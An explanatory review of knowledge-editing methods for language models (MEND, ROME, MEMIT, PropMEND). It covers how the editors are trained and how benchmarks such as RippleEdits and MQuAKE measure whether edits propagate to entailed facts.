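# Training editors and augmentation data to propagate knowledge edits to entailed facts

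## What should change when one fact is edited?

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the model. A model's factual knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it becomes outdated over time. Retraining is slow and expensive, so researchers have built methods that alter only a small part of the weights. These methods often work well for the edited fact but badly for facts that follow from it. For example, an edited model can name the new prime minister correctly and still get the prime minister's spouse wrong.

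Several groups have tried to fix this failure through training. Some train the editing method on examples of consequences, some use a database of facts to find what else has to change, and some write out the consequences as extra training text. Most of the experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (weights), which is small by 2026 standards, so some of the results may not carry over to larger models.

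### Facts and their consequences

Researchers write a fact as a triple, (subject, relation, object), for example (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). A knowledge graph is a database of triples, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The best-known public one is Wikidata. An edit is a change to a model's weights meant to replace or add one fact. Researchers usually write it as (s, r, o → o*), where the subject and relation stay the same and the object changes from o to o*.

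An entailed fact is one that must change, or becomes true, because of an edit together with other facts. An example is the edit (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham). Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026), so a model whose training text ends earlier needs this edit. Burnham was already married to Marie-France van Heel, and the edit doesn't change that. But together with the new triple, the marriage changes the answer to "Who is the British prime minister's spouse?" from Victoria Starmer to van Heel. The prime minister's birthplace likewise changes from London to the Liverpool area. Questions about the prime minister's spouse or birthplace are multi-hop questions, meaning that answering them requires chaining two or more facts. An edit propagates when the edited model answers these questions correctly,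 as well as the question of who the prime minister is.

Unlike the other facts, the party stays the same after the edit, because Starmer and Burnham both belong to Labour. A model that answers "Labour" may have inferred it from Burnham or ignored the edit, and we can't tell which from the answer. The 2024 handover is a better test because the party changed along with the name when Starmer's Labour defeated Rishi Sunak's Conservatives (AP, 2026).

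How far an edit's consequences reach is partly a matter of judgement. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, defined the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of that set the edit's severity. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes only a few facts, while moving Rome from Italy to France changes many, including the city's language and the country of the Colosseum. Some consequences follow by deduction (if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling), but others are only likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, that Lionel Messi's country of residence might change with his team.

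Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, relied more heavily on inferences that are only probable. They ran a rule-mining program over triples from DBpedia, another public knowledge graph, and prompted a language model to write test questions from the resulting rules. In one example, the rule is that spouses share a nationality, so an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian should make her husband Australian too. But spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that leaves the husband British isn't wrong. They found a gap of up to 24% between scores on direct and entailed questions, but questions like this one may account for some of it.

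### The editing methods

The simplest way to edit a fact is to fine-tune the model for a few steps on a sentence that states the new fact. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A LoRA adapter trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the model's weights and trains two small low-rank matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W, so the model uses W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together hold about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

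ROME and MEMIT are designed to make more targeted changes. ROME picks a layer where the fact seems to be stored and makes one small (rank-one) change to that layer's feedforward block. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers so that it can write many facts at once. MEND uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights or weight updates for another network. The hypernetwork takes the gradient that fine-tuning would have used and turns it into a different update. It learns to do this through meta-training, which means training an editor on many example edits so that it can make new edits well. MEND's original meta-training rewards correct answers to rewordings of the edited question and stable answers to unrelated questions. It doesn't reward correct answers about the edit's consequences, although researchers can train an editor for those too.

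### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits over 54 relations, from Wikidata. Some edits are real changes that were recent at the time, and others are deliberately false. Each comes with questions about related facts. The questions fall into six types. In their examples about Prince, the edit gives him a false sibling, a member of Parliament named Nicholas Carminowe.

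| Query type | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation change too | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact chains with a fact about the new object | The spouse of the UK's prime minister is Marie-France van Heel |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact holds when the question reaches the subject through another entity | The prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands is Andy Burnham |
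| Subject aliasing | The edited fact holds under the subject's other names | The prime minister of Britain is Andy Burnham |
| Forgetfulness | Where a relation allows several objects, the old ones remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay as they were | The capital of the UK is still London |

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) groups the types by purpose. Forgetfulness (which Cohen and colleagues call preservation) and relation specificity measure specificity, or how well an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. The other types measure efficacy, or whether the edit succeeded and propagated to entailed facts.

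The two compositional types differ in where the edit sits in the chain. In Compositionality I, the new object, Burnham, is an intermediate step, and the answer is his wife, whom the edit does not name. In Compositionality II, the answer is Burnham himself.

In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built longer chains by sampling two, three or four triples from Wikidata so that the object of each triple is the subject of the next. They used 37 common relations and well-known entities, and threw out any chain containing a fact that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could not recall by itself. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question that names the first subject and asks for the last object. To make the edits, the researchers replaced one or more objects along the chain with random ones that fit the relation, then worked out the new answer. They kept a case only if the answer changed,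 which would exclude the question about Burnham's party.

One chain in MQuAKE links the film character WALL-E to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to Stanton's employer, Pixar, and to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The first edit makes James Watt the creator. Wikidata lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, and a second edit moves that university to Beijing. After both edits, a model asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters should answer Beijing. MQuAKE has 9,218 such counterfactual cases. A companion set of 1,868 cases uses real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, such as the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

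### What the editors scored

Before any editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions in the counterfactual set correctly, scored against the old answers. Zhong and colleagues then made the edits for one case at a time and scored the model against the new answers, counting a case as correct if the model got any of the three phrasings right.

| Method on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions answered |
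|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% |

MEMIT wrote nearly every fact successfully but lost about five sixths of the multi-hop score. Missing knowledge can't explain much of this loss, because GPT-J could recall each unedited fact in the chains when asked for it separately. Prompting the model to reason in steps helped a little, raising ROME to 19.9% and the other two editors to about 12%. Without step-by-step reasoning, ROME and MEMIT did even worse on the real-world changes, scoring 0.3% against 34.3% for the unedited model. MEND scored 16.0% on those changes, and 38.2% with reasoning.

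These figures come from a corrected version of the test set. In the original 3,000-case sample, an edit from one case could change the right answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that these conflicts invalidated the answers to 998 cases for any method that holds all the edits at once. Zhong and colleagues fixed the sample in September 2024, and the collapse still occurs on the corrected version.

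These results are also from 2023, on models that are now old. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) reports similar results with newer editors. It tested several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits and checked that each edit had succeeded. Two of the methods are more recent: AlphaEdit, which confines a ROME-style update to directions that should not disturb other knowledge, and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate side memory of weights. The paper compared them all with retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged, looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt. The accuracies on Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

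| Method on Qwen2.5-7B | Overall | Propagation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Retrieval into the prompt | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| ROME | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| WISE | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Overall, retrieval beat every weight editor by a wide margin, and the weight editors barely differed from an unedited model. The last two columns show that ROME and AlphaEdit propagated some facts, but damaged so much of what should have stayed the same that the gains cancelled out. WISE propagated little and damaged little.

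The results for GPT-J were more mixed. Retrieval again came first overall, at 0.40, followed by WISE at 0.34, AlphaEdit at 0.14 and ROME at 0.13. WISE slightly outscored retrieval on propagation, 0.48 to 0.46, but its preservation score fell to 0.07. Singh ran WISE in a mode that accumulates edits but restored the weights after each edit for the other methods, so its scores are not strictly comparable with theirs. MEMIT was not part of this test. Still, for someone who only needs correct answers about a changed fact, these results suggest supplying the fact in the prompt rather than editing the weights.

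### Copying

A propagation score can greatly overstate how well an edit has propagated. Suppose fine-tuning on "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham" only makes the model more likely to produce "Andy Burnham" whenever a question mentions a prime minister. The model will answer the Stonehenge question and every aliasing question correctly without having connected the new fact to anything, but it will get the question about the spouse wrong.

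Liu, Durrett and Choi found that 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set have an answer that appears in the text of the edit, so a model could answer them by copying. The share is 100% for Compositionality II and subject aliasing, 55.2% for logical generalization, and 11.7% for Compositionality I. Among efficacy questions, it is 46.4% (1,373 of 2,959). The researchers therefore report separate scores for these verbatim questions and for non-verbatim questions, whose answers cannot be copied from the edit.

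Fine-tuning all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each new fact raised accuracy on the verbatim efficacy questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but accuracy on the non-verbatim ones fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. A single average over both would have looked like a large improvement in propagation, even though propagation had not improved.

MQuAKE has the same weakness. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained one LoRA adapter per case on the edit and six paraphrases of it, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 have the edit's new object as their final answer, and the fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89% of those correctly. On 213 questions where the new object is only an intermediate step, they answered about 30% correctly. The unedited models, using their original facts, answered 51 to 54% correctly on the same chains.

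The wrong answers also suggest copying. In a quarter to a half of their errors on the stepping-stone questions, the fine-tuned models answered with the new object, which is like answering "Andy Burnham" when asked to name the prime minister's spouse. Larger models did only a little better, with fine-tuning reaching 38% at 14 billion parameters. Shi's own training method reaches 62 to 71% on the smaller models, so editing weights can work better than the fine-tuning results suggest.

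Some editors do poorly even on verbatim questions, though. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested ROME on LLaMA2-7B with 120 edits of well-known entities from RippleEdits. The edited model gave the new answer to the direct question 99% of the time and to aliasing questions 73% of the time. It answered only 20% of Compositionality I questions and 4% of Compositionality II questions correctly, even though the answer to every Compositionality II question is the object that ROME had just written. Shi saw a similar result with AlphaEdit and attributes it to the edit being keyed to the subject's name, so that a question about the country where Stonehenge stands doesn't trigger an edit about the United Kingdom because it never mentions that name. A low verbatim score therefore still means failure, but a high one is weak evidence of propagation.

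### The recovered share

A model can fail even a non-verbatim question for reasons unrelated to the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi point out that many RippleEdits questions concern obscure facts. A model that has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are cannot name the prime minister's siblings, even if it has learned that Starmer holds the office. Cohen and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose supporting facts the model could not recall. This avoids penalizing a model for missing background knowledge, but it means that each model is tested on a different set of questions.

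Another remedy is to compare the edited model with the same model, unedited, when it has the new fact in front of it. The in-context baseline is the unedited model's accuracy when the new fact is placed in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by opening the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, and on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model lacks the same background facts in both conditions, so the gap that remains comes mostly from how well the edit went in. The recovered share expresses an editor's gain as a fraction of the gain from the prompt:

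$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{edited accuracy} - \text{unedited accuracy}}{\text{in-context baseline} - \text{unedited accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model answers 10% of the propagation questions correctly before editing, 50% with the new fact in the prompt, and 30% after an edit to its weights. The recovered share is (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5, so the edit produces half the improvement that the prompt does. A share of 0 means the edit left accuracy unchanged, and a negative share means the edit lowered it.

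On Qwen2.5-7B, Singh's propagation scores imply that ROME recovers about 0.30 of the gain from retrieval, the in-context baseline, while AlphaEdit recovers about 0.40 and WISE about 0.02. The scores mix verbatim and non-verbatim questions, so they probably overstate how well the editors propagate edits. On the non-verbatim efficacy questions of Liu, Durrett and Choi, the small Llama model reaches 22.4% with the fact in its prompt. MEMIT reaches 12.7%, recovering 0.27 of the gain, and full fine-tuning recovers −0.11.

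The measure is misleading on verbatim questions, where the same fine-tuned model scores 76.0% and the in-context baseline scores 36.7%. The resulting recovered share of about 2.6 reflects copying and the 1-billion-parameter model's poor use of its prompt.

The baseline also depends on the wording of the prompt. Cao and colleagues put edits in LLaMA2-7B's prompt using IKE, a method that adds worked demonstrations, and got 6% on Compositionality I and 0% on Compositionality II. Dividing by such a low baseline would make almost any editor look good. A recovered share therefore means little without the three accuracies used to calculate it, all measured on the same model and questions.

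## How is an editor trained to propagate a fact?

MEND answered only 8% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, and its meta-training included no questions about the consequences of an edit. PropMEND, a later editor, keeps most of MEND's design but trains the hypernetwork on such questions.

### KnowledgeEditor

Fine-tuning on a fact uses a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient measures, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and fine-tuning moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A model fine-tuned on only one fact tends to overfit. It repeats the new answer but fails on rewordings, or starts giving wrong answers to unrelated questions. Hypernetwork editors change the gradient to prevent this.

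De Cao, Aziz and Titov built an early editor of this kind, KnowledgeEditor, in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021). Its hypernetwork is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time. It reads the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. For each weight matrix W it then outputs a mask m, an offset b and a single number α, which give the edited matrix:

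$$W' = W - \alpha\,(m \odot \nabla_W L) + b$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask scales each entry of the gradient, while the offset adds a separate change. In meta-training, the hypernetwork was trained to make the new answer likely for the question and its paraphrases. A constraint limited how much the model's predictions on other inputs could change.

KnowledgeEditor worked well on small models but not on larger ones. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured how often an edited model answered both the edited question and its rewordings correctly. KnowledgeEditor scored 98% on BART-base, which has 139 million parameters, but only 3 to 4% on T5 models with 2.8 and 11 billion parameters. Mitchell and colleagues suspect two causes. The LSTM has to translate a sentence into weight changes without taking the gradient as input,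 though the gradient contains information about which weights matter for the answer. Its mask and offset are also both rank-one matrices, however much information the edit contains.

### How MEND shrinks the gradient

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives the hypernetwork the gradient itself. This is difficult because the gradient is so large. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it has 16.8 million entries, and even the simplest network that takes all of them as input and outputs two vectors of length 4,096 would need about 137 billion parameters.

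But the gradient for one token in a linear layer contains far less information than its size suggests. Let u be the layer's input for that token and z = Wu its output. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which ordinary backpropagation computes anyway. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying u<sub>j</sub> and adding the result to z<sub>i</sub>. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore δ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>, and the whole matrix is the outer product δuᵀ. For a layer with three inputs and three outputs, it might look like this:

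$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank one. Six numbers determine all nine entries, and 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

MEND's hypernetwork takes u and δ as input and outputs two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃. Their outer product replaces the gradient, and the edit is W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. Suppose the hypernetwork turns the vectors above into ũ = (2, 1, 1) and δ̃ = (1, −1, 0). The new update is

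$$\tilde\delta \tilde u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the edited layer receives some other input v, its output changes by −α(ũ·v)δ̃. So ũ determines which inputs the edit affects, and δ̃ determines how the output changes for those inputs.

Suppose this layer receives v = (0, 3, 0) when the model reads a question about the prime minister's spouse. The original gradient has zeros in its second column, so fine-tuning on the new fact would leave the layer's response to this question unchanged. The transformed update has nonzero entries in that column, and with α = 0.1 it shifts the output by (−0.3, 0.3, 0). Real layers have thousands of inputs and the overlap is rarely exactly zero, but changing ũ can still extend an edit to questions that plain fine-tuning would barely affect. The hypernetwork has to do this without seeing the spouse question,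 using only what it has learned from other edits.

A real edit contains several tokens. MEND transforms the pair of vectors for each token separately and adds the resulting matrices, so the total update can have a rank of 10 or even 100.

The hypernetwork is a small feedforward network with one hidden layer. Layers whose weight matrices have the same shape share one hypernetwork, but each layer has its own learned scale and offset. The hypernetwork initially passes its inputs through unchanged, so meta-training begins with the ordinary gradient and learns corrections to it. This starting point matters a lot on some tasks. In a text-generation test on distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, edit success fell from 86% to 27% when Mitchell and colleagues started from random weights. It fell to 2% when they stopped rescaling the inputs to a common range.

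### What MEND learns to do

Meta-training has two nested loops. The inner loop makes one edit, and the outer loop scores the edited model and improves the hypernetwork.

In MEND's inner loop, the unedited model reads a question x and computes the loss on the new answer y, which is −log p<sub>W</sub>(y | x). Backpropagation gives u and δ for each editable matrix, the hypernetwork transforms them, and subtracting the result gives the edited weights W̃. The outer loop then computes a second loss on the edited model:

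$$L_{\text{outer}} = -c\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

Here x′ is a paraphrase of the question, and the first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to x′. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's predictions before and after the edit on an unrelated input, x<sub>loc</sub>. The constant c, which Mitchell and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two terms.

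Adam, a standard optimizer, then adjusts the hypernetwork to lower the outer loss. The language model's weights return to their original values before the next edit.

One training example teaches a model that Mount Andrews is in South America. The edit question is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" and its paraphrase is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?" The unrelated question is about which fictional work a character from the soap opera *EastEnders* belongs to. The loss doesn't depend on what else is true of a mountain in South America, so a hypernetwork can score perfectly by making "South America" more likely whenever a question resembles the original.

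MEND learned this task well, scoring 88 to 89% on the two T5 models where KnowledgeEditor had failed. But it sometimes applied the new answer too widely. After an edit that named Opel as the maker of the Astra, a 770-million-parameter T5 model also answered "Opel" when asked who makes the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it had answered both questions correctly before the edit. The locality term does little to prevent this, because a randomly chosen unrelated question is rarely about another car.

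Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not check whether a model that had learned that Boris Johnson was prime minister could also answer whether he was a private citizen. This omission was normal in editing research, which, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), has traditionally tested the edited prompt, its paraphrases and unrelated prompts. MEND's training covers the same three kinds of prompt.

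### An early attempt to train on consequences

An obvious remedy is to add an edit's consequences to the outer loss. Hase and colleagues tried this in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), soon after MEND appeared. They studied whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it, using models fine-tuned for fact-checking and question answering.

Hase and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the edited model for judging entailed statements correctly, alongside the usual terms for paraphrases and unrelated inputs. They tested it on LeapOfThought, a dataset of true-or-false statements in which some follow from others. For instance, an edit might teach the model that a certain animal is a mammal, and the test would check whether the model now accepts that the animal is warm-blooded. The extra term did not help, so they left it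 out of their final objective.

This result shows that putting consequences in the loss isn't enough by itself. It doesn't rule out the idea, though, because the hypernetwork had little to learn from. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information, and a model can often guess it correctly. A question such as "Who is the prime minister's spouse?" has thousands of possible answers, so a correct one is much better evidence that the model has connected the two facts.

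### PropMEND's two losses

PropMEND also trains on consequences, but with open-ended questions and MEND's gradient-based hypernetwork. Liu and colleagues changed both losses. Each training example consists of a new fact f, written as ordinary text, and P questions about its consequences, with answers. In the outer loss, these questions replace the paraphrase:

$$L_{\text{outer}} = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

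The first term, apart from the constant c, is the mean negative log-likelihood of the answers. It is small only if the edited model gives high probability to the right answers about consequences. The KL term is the same as in MEND.

The inner loss becomes the ordinary language-modelling loss on the text of the fact:

$$L_{\text{inner}} = -\log p_{W}(f) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{W}(f_t \mid f_{<t})$$

MEND needs a question and an answer and computes its loss only on the answer. PropMEND computes its loss on every token, so it can use any fact written as text, including a short passage that states several facts. MEND would need that passage split into separate question-answer pairs.

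Liu and colleagues also changed which layers the hypernetwork edits. By default, MEND edits the feedforward blocks of the top three layers. PropMEND edits the top 12 of the 16 layers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and roughly the top half of the 28 layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found that including lower layers improves propagation. This is likely because a model answering a multi-hop question has to identify the prime minister before it can look up the spouse. If the new prime minister's name appears only in the last three layers, few layers are left for the second step.

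The new outer loss matters most of these changes. When Liu and colleagues switched the propagation questions back to paraphrases and changed nothing else, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

### One edit in meta-training

Liu and colleagues use the fact "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK" as an example, with two questions about its consequences. One asks what year the prime minister was born (1962), and the other asks for the prime minister's party (Labour). One step of meta-training on this example goes as follows:

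1. The unedited model reads the sentence about Starmer and computes the inner loss over all its tokens. Backpropagation gives a pair of vectors, u and δ, for each token in each editable matrix.
2. The hypernetwork transforms each pair into ũ and δ̃. Adding up their outer products and subtracting the total, scaled by the learned step size, gives the edited weights.
3. The edited model reads the two questions without the sentence about Starmer. Suppose it gives "1962" a probability of 0.02 and "Labour Party" a probability of 0.25. The negative logarithms are 3.91 and 1.39, and their mean is 2.65.
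4. The original and edited models both read an unrelated question from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Suppose the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.03. With c = 0.1, the outer loss is 0.1 × 2.65 + 0.03 = 0.295.
5. Backpropagation carries this loss through the edited weights and into the hypernetwork. Adam adjusts the hypernetwork and the step sizes, and the training program discards the edited weights.

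In practice, each adjustment averages over ten edits. The RippleEdits training set contains 3,686 edits with 33,982 questions, or about nine per edit.

The year 1962 doesn't appear in the sentence about Starmer, so copying from that sentence can't lower this part of the loss. The hypernetwork is meant to lower it by changing the weights so that "the prime minister of the UK" leads the model to the information it already stores about Starmer, including his birth year. But a large hypernetwork could instead memorize the answers to its training questions and write them into the model along with the fact. Both strategies would look equally good during meta-training, so telling them apart requires testing on facts and relations that the hypernetwork hasn't seen.

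### What PropMEND costs

After meta-training, PropMEND needs only the sentence that states a new fact to make an edit. The model computes one gradient from that sentence, the hypernetwork transforms it, and the result is used to update the weights. No person or language model has to write questions, paraphrases or implications about the new fact. This is the main practical difference from methods that fine-tune on generated text, which need new text for every edit, while PropMEND needs questions only for meta-training.

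Each edit is therefore quick. Liu and colleagues timed 50 test examples on the Qwen model, which took 61 seconds without editing. PropMEND added 102 seconds, compared with 1,059 for MEMIT and 1,442 for full fine-tuning with four gradient steps per fact. PropMEND also added about 10 gigabytes of memory, compared with 25 for full fine-tuning. These figures exclude meta-training, which could run for up to a million steps, so someone with only a few facts to change might never save enough time to make up for it.

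The hypernetwork can also be very large. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that it is as large as the edited model, though its size depends on how much the layers share. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report one hypernetwork with 163 million parameters and another with 3.4 billion, more than twice the size of the model, because it has a separate network for each edited matrix. An editor built this way for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be extremely expensive, and Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

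They also trained and tested PropMEND on one edit at a time, starting from the original model, so its behaviour after many edits is unknown. MEND's results with many edits are a reason for concern. When Mitchell and colleagues applied 125 edits to BART-base at once, MEND's success rate fell from 98% to 67%, even though they had trained it for that number of edits.

Making edits one after another is also a problem, because the hypernetwork learns to transform the gradients of one particular set of weights and every edit changes those weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MEND gradually deteriorates as the weights move away from their starting values, until it can no longer edit at all. The survey also describes MALMEN, a successor to MEND that can edit thousands of facts simultaneously. Liu and colleagues suggest training PropMEND with several gradient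 updates in the inner loop, but they did not test this.

The PropMEND evaluation also covered only short answers. In a preliminary study, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse when a question called for a long answer. The outer loss may explain this, since it rewards short answers and has no term to preserve the model's ability to write at length about the new fact.

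## Does the trained editor work on unseen relations?

When test questions resemble its meta-training questions, PropMEND propagates a new fact about as well as putting the fact in the prompt does. About half of that gain remains when the questions involve new relations, and about a fifth when the entities are new too. Some of the gain on familiar questions probably comes from answers the hypernetwork memorized.

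### Results on RippleEdits

Liu and colleagues first tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 RippleEdits edits held out from meta-training. They had already fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, so that it would give short answers. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a reference answer.

On non-verbatim efficacy questions, PropMEND raised the score from 9.2% to 22.4%. This matched the in-context baseline, so PropMEND recovered all of the gain from putting the facts in the prompt. MEMIT, the best of the other editors, reached 12.7%. Weight editors rarely match prompting. None of those that Singh tested on Qwen2.5-7B recovered half of the gain from retrieval, but that comparison left out PropMEND and used a larger model.

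The scores on the six question types were as follows:

| Query type | No edit | Fact in prompt | Full fine-tuning | PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 13.5% | 31.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Compositionality I | 11.0% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| Compositionality II | 9.3% | 22.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Subject aliasing | 8.2% | 39.2% | 93.0% | 82.1% |
| Relation specificity | 29.0% | 30.0% | 17.8% | 35.6% |
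| Forgetfulness | 10.4% | 13.6% | 3.3% | 27.3% |

Compositionality I is the best test of propagation here because few of its answers appear in the edit. PropMEND scores slightly higher than the prompt on it. The high scores on Compositionality II and aliasing could come from copying answers from the edit, as they do for full fine-tuning.

A good edit should leave the relation specificity score at 29.0%, and the prompt almost does, but PropMEND unexpectedly raises it to 35.6%. An edit that gives Prince a false sibling contains no information about who his mother is, so the improvement must come from the hypernetwork's training, in which more than a third of the questions were of this type. The hypernetwork may have learned what answers to such questions usually look like, or some of the answers themselves. Either would also raise the score on efficacy questions, so some of the 13-point gain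 on non-verbatim questions may not be propagation.

The grading method also affects the comparison. When Liu and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, PropMEND scored 17.3% on non-verbatim questions and the prompt scored 12.4%. Exact match favors an editor trained on the dataset's own answers, because the editor learns how the dataset words them.

### Controlled RippleEdit

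RippleEdits can't show whether an editor generalizes to new relations, because it doesn't separate them from familiar ones. Many of its facts are also too obscure for a small model to know. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, which links invented people and companies to famous entities.

Each edit is a short story that connects one invented subject to three real entities of the same type. In one story, Elizabeth Ruiz comes from Kenya, spends most of her adult life in Malaysia and retires to Egypt. An efficacy question asks for the capital of the country where she spent most of her adult life. The answer, Kuala Lumpur, is not in the story. A matching specificity question asks for the capital of Malaysia directly, which shows whether the model knows the fact it has to combine with the story.

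The real entities are people, countries, languages, events, organizations, species and creative works. Liu and colleagues started with 760 entities and 48 relations and took the answers from GPT-4.1. They kept only what a lightly trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model could mostly answer, which left 189 entities and 38 relations. They used 152 of the entities and 31 of the relations for meta-training and held out the rest.

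The training set has 4,000 stories, and there are four test sets:

| Test set | Entity | Relation | Example of what a question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | Familiar | Familiar | The capital of Malaysia |
| New entities | Held out | Familiar | The capital of Portugal |
| New relations | Familiar | Held out | The largest religion in Malaysia |
| Both new | Held out | Held out | The largest religion in Portugal |

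The questions refer to the country only through the invented subject, for example as the country where Ruiz spent most of her adult life.

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA and then on 500 questions about the entities and relations in the new dataset. Before any edits, the fine-tuned model answered 87 to 91% of the specificity questions correctly on all four test sets. Since it could usually recall the second fact, an efficacy score far below that range means that the edit failed to connect the two facts.

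### New entities and new relations

The efficacy scores on the four test sets were as follows:

| Method on Qwen2.5-1.5B | In domain | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Fact in prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEND | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
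| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND's recovered share | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

PropMEND outperforms every other weight editor on all four sets, but its lead over the best of them shrinks from 48 points in domain to 6.5 points when both the entity and the relation are new. The prompt's score drops only 11 points between the same two sets, so harder questions explain little of PropMEND's decline.

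The 6.5-point lead is probably real. The last test set has 447 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 3.5 points either way, and Liu and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. But those questions cover only seven relations, and seven other relations could easily have given a different score.

Results were similar on two Llama models. When both the entities and the relations were new, PropMEND scored 18.3% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 19.2% on the 3-billion-parameter model. The recovered shares are 0.36 and 0.28, higher than Qwen's 0.20. The smaller model's share is high mainly because that model makes poor use of its prompt, scoring only 31.7% even when the prompt contains the new fact.

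PropMEND also does some damage when the entities are new. On the Qwen model, the specificity score fell from 89.9% to 83.0% for new entities, and from 91.1% to 85.8% when both the entities and the relations were new. Putting the fact in the prompt lowered these scores too, to 86.9% and 81.5%, so it did less damage than PropMEND in the first case and more in the second.

### Signs of memorization

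PropMEND loses almost half of its gain when the entity is new, even though the model can give the capital of Portugal about as reliably as the capital of Malaysia. This suggests that the hypernetwork did not learn only to connect Ruiz with what the model already stores about a country.

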